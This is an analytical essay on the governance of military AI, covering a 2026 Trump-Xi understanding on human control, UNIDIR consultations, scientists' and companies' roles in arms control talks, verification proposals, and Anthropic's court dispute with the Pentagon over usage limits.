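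Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also said the agreement covered "any military decisions", which is much broader. No written statement released after the talks settles which version is right, and neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

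Even the broader version would change little about decision support, where a human is involved by definition, because an officer who approves every alarm on the screen would still comply. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) similarly argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary for nuclear weapons but has no agreed definition or accountability mechanism. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits, which would at least give other governments something to check.

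### What did UNIDIR's consultations find?

UNIDIR facilitated five regional consultations on military AI in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, to prepare for the third REAIM summit. Afina, who attended all five, summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Participants favoured hotlines, shared incident reports and unofficial dialogues between experts, such as the one between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. They also recommended starting with the easiest measures. Some cited the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Xi and Biden reached in 2024 and that other nuclear powers might join.

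Participants said that confidentiality and mistrust make governments reluctant to share even examples of how they use AI. Some of the mistrust concerns companies, which might sell the same system to an adversary. Participants suggested contract clauses against such sales, to be judged case by case.

At each consultation, participants voted on ten kinds of assurance they would want when buying a military AI system. For decision support, they gave high priority to repeated legal reviews, consistent reliability and information about the system before deployment, which is close to what Persi Paoli and colleagues wanted governments and companies to publish. Review by an independent third party did poorly for every type of system. It received almost no votes in Islamabad, where participants stressed state control of data, while the European and North American group was more open to it. Participants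 worried that outside reviewers would learn secrets, and some proposed vetting the reviewers or giving the task to a parliamentary body.

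## How should scientists, AI companies and civil society take part?

In *Manifestos and open letters*, Vignard (2018) asked scientists who worry about military AI to attend the talks on it, a request that is easier to grant than outside review of military software. She wrote the essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in her own name, not UNIDIR's. It is mostly about autonomous weapons, though it ends by extending the argument to AI and international security in general.

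### Why an open letter is not enough

In an open letter of August 2017, AI and robotics researchers and company founders urged the CCW's member states to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, warning that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." The essay responds to that letter.

The letter reminded Vignard of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which 11 prominent intellectuals, ten of them Nobel laureates, warned about nuclear weapons. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss such dangers with people from government, diplomacy and the military. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, but Vignard notes that many would call the manifesto's own effect on disarmament limited.

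Vignard finds it paradoxical that a society might praise researchers for inventing phone assistants and driverless cars, yet discount their judgement when they urge caution about weapons. But she thinks letters alone are not enough. Warnings that scientists issue "from afar" risk "being dismissed as advocacy", even when they rest on technical knowledge that the diplomats lack.

Every delegation had arms control expertise, but only a few had specialists in AI or robotics. Vignard lists four open problems that researchers are best placed to explain: AI systems are opaque, they can be biased, they can fail in environments their designers did not anticipate, and adversaries can easily fool them. The 2020 joint report later applied all four to decision support. A diplomat who hears that a program is 95% accurate may not think to ask which images the developers tested it on, but an engineer probably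 would. Researchers can also tell delegates what is still unknown. Vignard's model for this work is legal scholars, who had moved beyond general alarm and set out specific questions that autonomy raises for humanitarian and human rights law.

Vignard wants more researchers, professional societies and companies to attend CCW meetings, and she wants governments to put independent scientists on their delegations. The CCW is unusually open for an arms control forum, and observers can often address meetings and organise side events. In 2017 the chair invited many scientists to assess the state of the technology, but few other scientists attended.

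This would cost little, and objections seem unlikely. But it helps only to the extent that delegates lack understanding, and a government that understands a weapon well may still want it. A scientist who joins a delegation also gives up some independence in exchange for access, since the delegation speaks for its government.

### What the test ban had

States have given scientists much more to do than attend meetings. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe the Group of Scientific Experts, which states set up in 1976 to work out which technologies could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Its work preceded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, whose negotiation drew Vignard into the field. The body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also employs hundreds of technical experts.

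The CCW has no equivalent. Some states brought technical advisers, mostly from national research establishments or universities. The cyber talks were even more closed, and states held their first informal consultations with companies and other outsiders only in December 2019.

Members of a standing group, unlike a series of guest speakers, can work on the same question for years and develop methods that rival governments accept. The test ban group had an easier question, though, because instruments in other countries can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion. Even so, two decades of technical work did not resolve the political disagreements, and the test ban has still not entered into force.

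Another difference is that much of the independent expertise in earlier arms control was in universities, whereas a large part of the expertise on AI is in companies. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect many states to see a real or perceived conflict of interest in taking advice from a company's engineers. Relations between states and companies also vary, since some firms are private and others wholly or partly state-owned.

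The companies had not pushed to take part. A few large technology firms contributed to the cyber talks, but the leading AI companies were "noticeably absent" from the talks on autonomous weapons, perhaps because they feared bad publicity.

Some of their employees were more outspoken. In 2018 more than 4,000 people at Google protested against its work on Project Maven, writing, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Workers at Amazon and Microsoft also questioned defence contracts. Decision support had become publicly controversial while diplomats were still discussing only weapons. Google did not renew its Maven contract, but other companies continued the work.

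Persi Paoli and colleagues say companies should build legal and ethical considerations into how they develop AI and take part consistently in national and international regulation. Both apply especially to firms that sell to armed forces or whose civilian algorithms could have military uses. In return, they say, arms control specialists should give companies a real opportunity to contribute and go to the industry's own meetings.

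Companies are worth involving early. In 2018 CCW delegations divided the life of an autonomous weapon into six stages, from political direction before development to assessment after use, and thought industry standards were most relevant to research, development and testing. In decision-support systems, those are the stages when someone chooses the training data and decides what counts as an error, long before an officer sees an alarm.

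### Civil society as a way in

Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that scientists had no formal way to take part in the talks on autonomous weapons, so most who cared about the issue joined through advocacy groups. They name the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members include researchers in robotics and AI.

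This complicates Vignard's warning about advocacy. She cites prominent researchers in these two groups as having spoken at the meetings and organised side events, which is what she wanted others to do. Joining a campaign may make a scientist easier to dismiss, but for many it was also the most practical way to get into the meetings.

Advocacy has also helped to win a treaty, the 1997 mine ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began a few years earlier with six organisations, lobbied governments and roused public opinion. Persi Paoli and colleagues call it and other non-governmental organisations instrumental in the treaty's adoption.

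Decision support is a harder subject for such a campaign because the survivor of an air strike cannot tell whether software picked out his vehicle, whereas the cause of a landmine injury is obvious. Civil society may therefore contribute most by collecting evidence, as Airwars did when it counted strikes and deaths in Somalia. Civil society groups can also do technical work without government direction. For example, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of scientists, lawyers and negotiation specialists, has drafted options for a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

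### A scientist who went to Geneva

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried much of what Vignard recommends before she wrote her essay. He describes his efforts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). He had worked on verification for the nuclear test ban for more than a decade when Human Rights Watch asked him in 2013 to support a new campaign against killer robots.

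In 2015 the CCW invited him to explain autonomy, say whether autonomous weapons were feasible and weigh the case for them. He compared such a weapon to a chess program, whose author writes the code and presses "start" but does not choose the moves. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". This gap supports Vignard's diagnosis and shows that campaigners needed technical advice as much as diplomats did.

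Russell then appealed to national self-interest. He argued that small armed drones could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch a million of them without a million operators. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspects they wanted to keep their military superiority over anyone else who developed such weapons.

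Russell and his allies concluded that they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations". In July 2015 they published an open letter calling for a ban, which predates the letter Vignard discusses. It was signed by 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others. In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that kill selected people. It premiered at a CCW meeting and soon had millions of views online. Russia's ambassador asked angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled the Kargu, an attack drone that, according to a later UN report, autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

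Russell also joined a small group that Max Tegmark convened in 2019, which included both supporters and opponents of a ban. The group considered prohibiting only weapons below a certain size, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. In 2022 Russell judged that advocacy, public outreach and small expert meetings had "all yielded little progress so far".

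His experience suggests that scientists can't change a major power's policy just by attending. It is weaker evidence against Vignard's claim that they would bring rigour and narrow the gap in understanding, and one invited speaker's experience is a poor guide to what a standing expert body could do. The petition and the film did not produce a treaty either, so the record does not show that public pressure works better. Scientists probably need both technical briefings and public pressure, since briefings can help delegates who already want limits, but other delegates may need pressure from home.

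Issues in Science and Technology describes an older case that is more encouraging for letter writers. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. His successor, Richard Nixon, renounced the weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would make the United States less secure. The scientists' warning matched an interest the government could recognise as its own. The United States has not decided that renouncing autonomous weapons would serve its interests, and it is even less likely to decide that about targeting software, which its forces already use every day.

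### Would companies write their own rules?

Conflicts of interest are a greater worry now than in 2020. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a SIPRI study of the AI community, found that OpenAI, Google and Meta were no longer reluctant to take military contracts. The largest companies generally preferred light national regulation to international rules, and voluntary pledges to legal duties. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, companies lobbied against a legal duty to evaluate whether their models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and member states settled on a voluntary code of practice.

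That dispute concerned civilian models, but a company that sells targeting software has a similar reason to resist strict tests. When its engineer tells a meeting that a proposed test is technically impossible, diplomats without technical staff cannot easily tell whether the engineer is right or is protecting a contract. They could reduce the risk of being misled by hearing from competing firms and universities, asking experts to disclose their contracts, and doing all the drafting themselves.

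UNIDIR has brought companies in through the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which it launched with Microsoft and which first met in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) argue in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that governance needs industry because much of the research and money is in industry, and needs civil society for evidence, transparency and public trust. RAISE participants chose six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, management of systems throughout their life, and destabilisation.

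Microsoft also helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the 2020 report, alongside several governments. UNIDIR discloses this funding. It does not prove influence, but a sceptical delegate could reasonably ask about it.

RAISE supplied the agenda for a conference in Geneva in March 2025, where employees of Microsoft and smaller AI firms spoke. Experts can be useful even on apparently minor matters. For example, Afina and Mannsperger report in *Benchmark I* that unofficial talks between Chinese and American specialists had run into confusion because one Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". They still list "Who should be at the table?" among the open questions.

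In February 2026 UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project to write guidelines for companies that work on military AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* covers choices about design, data, testing and support after deployment, for which the 2020 report wanted companies to accept responsibility. The guidelines are voluntary, and the largest companies prefer voluntary rules.

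### Are the scientists ready?

Boulanin and colleagues held workshops with graduate students and interviewed small AI firms, and found that many had only a superficial understanding of how their work could threaten peace and security. Science and engineering courses rarely teach the subject, and universities do not reward young researchers for thinking about misuse. Boulanin and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. If it is typical, many of the scientists Vignard wants in Geneva would need some preparation before they could help diplomats.

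Others want scientists to do more than advise. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research because nobody yet has the tools to verify an agreement. They draw a comparison with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Specialists built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

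Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, suggest that governments agree which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data or logs. They also propose tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing power that armies use for AI, if research confirms that more computing power means more risk. That condition is a serious obstacle for decision support, because a program that detects vehicles can run on modest hardware, so a limit on computing power might miss it.

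They acknowledge the objections that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy and that states have failed for decades to agree on verification for biological weapons. Still, theirs is the closest recent proposal to the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. It gives researchers a problem to solve, which may attract more of them than an invitation to observe a meeting.

### When a company refuses

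A supplier can also try to limit military AI through its contracts. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

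Anthropic challenged the decision in court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

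In this case the supplier wanted tighter limits than its government did, which complicates the worry about companies. But one supplier's limits can achieve little. After Google left Maven, other firms took over, and the Pentagon can now turn to companies that set fewer conditions. A rule binding every supplier would remove that option, but the government would have to adopt it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare might not have covered decision support anyway, because an officer still approves the strike.
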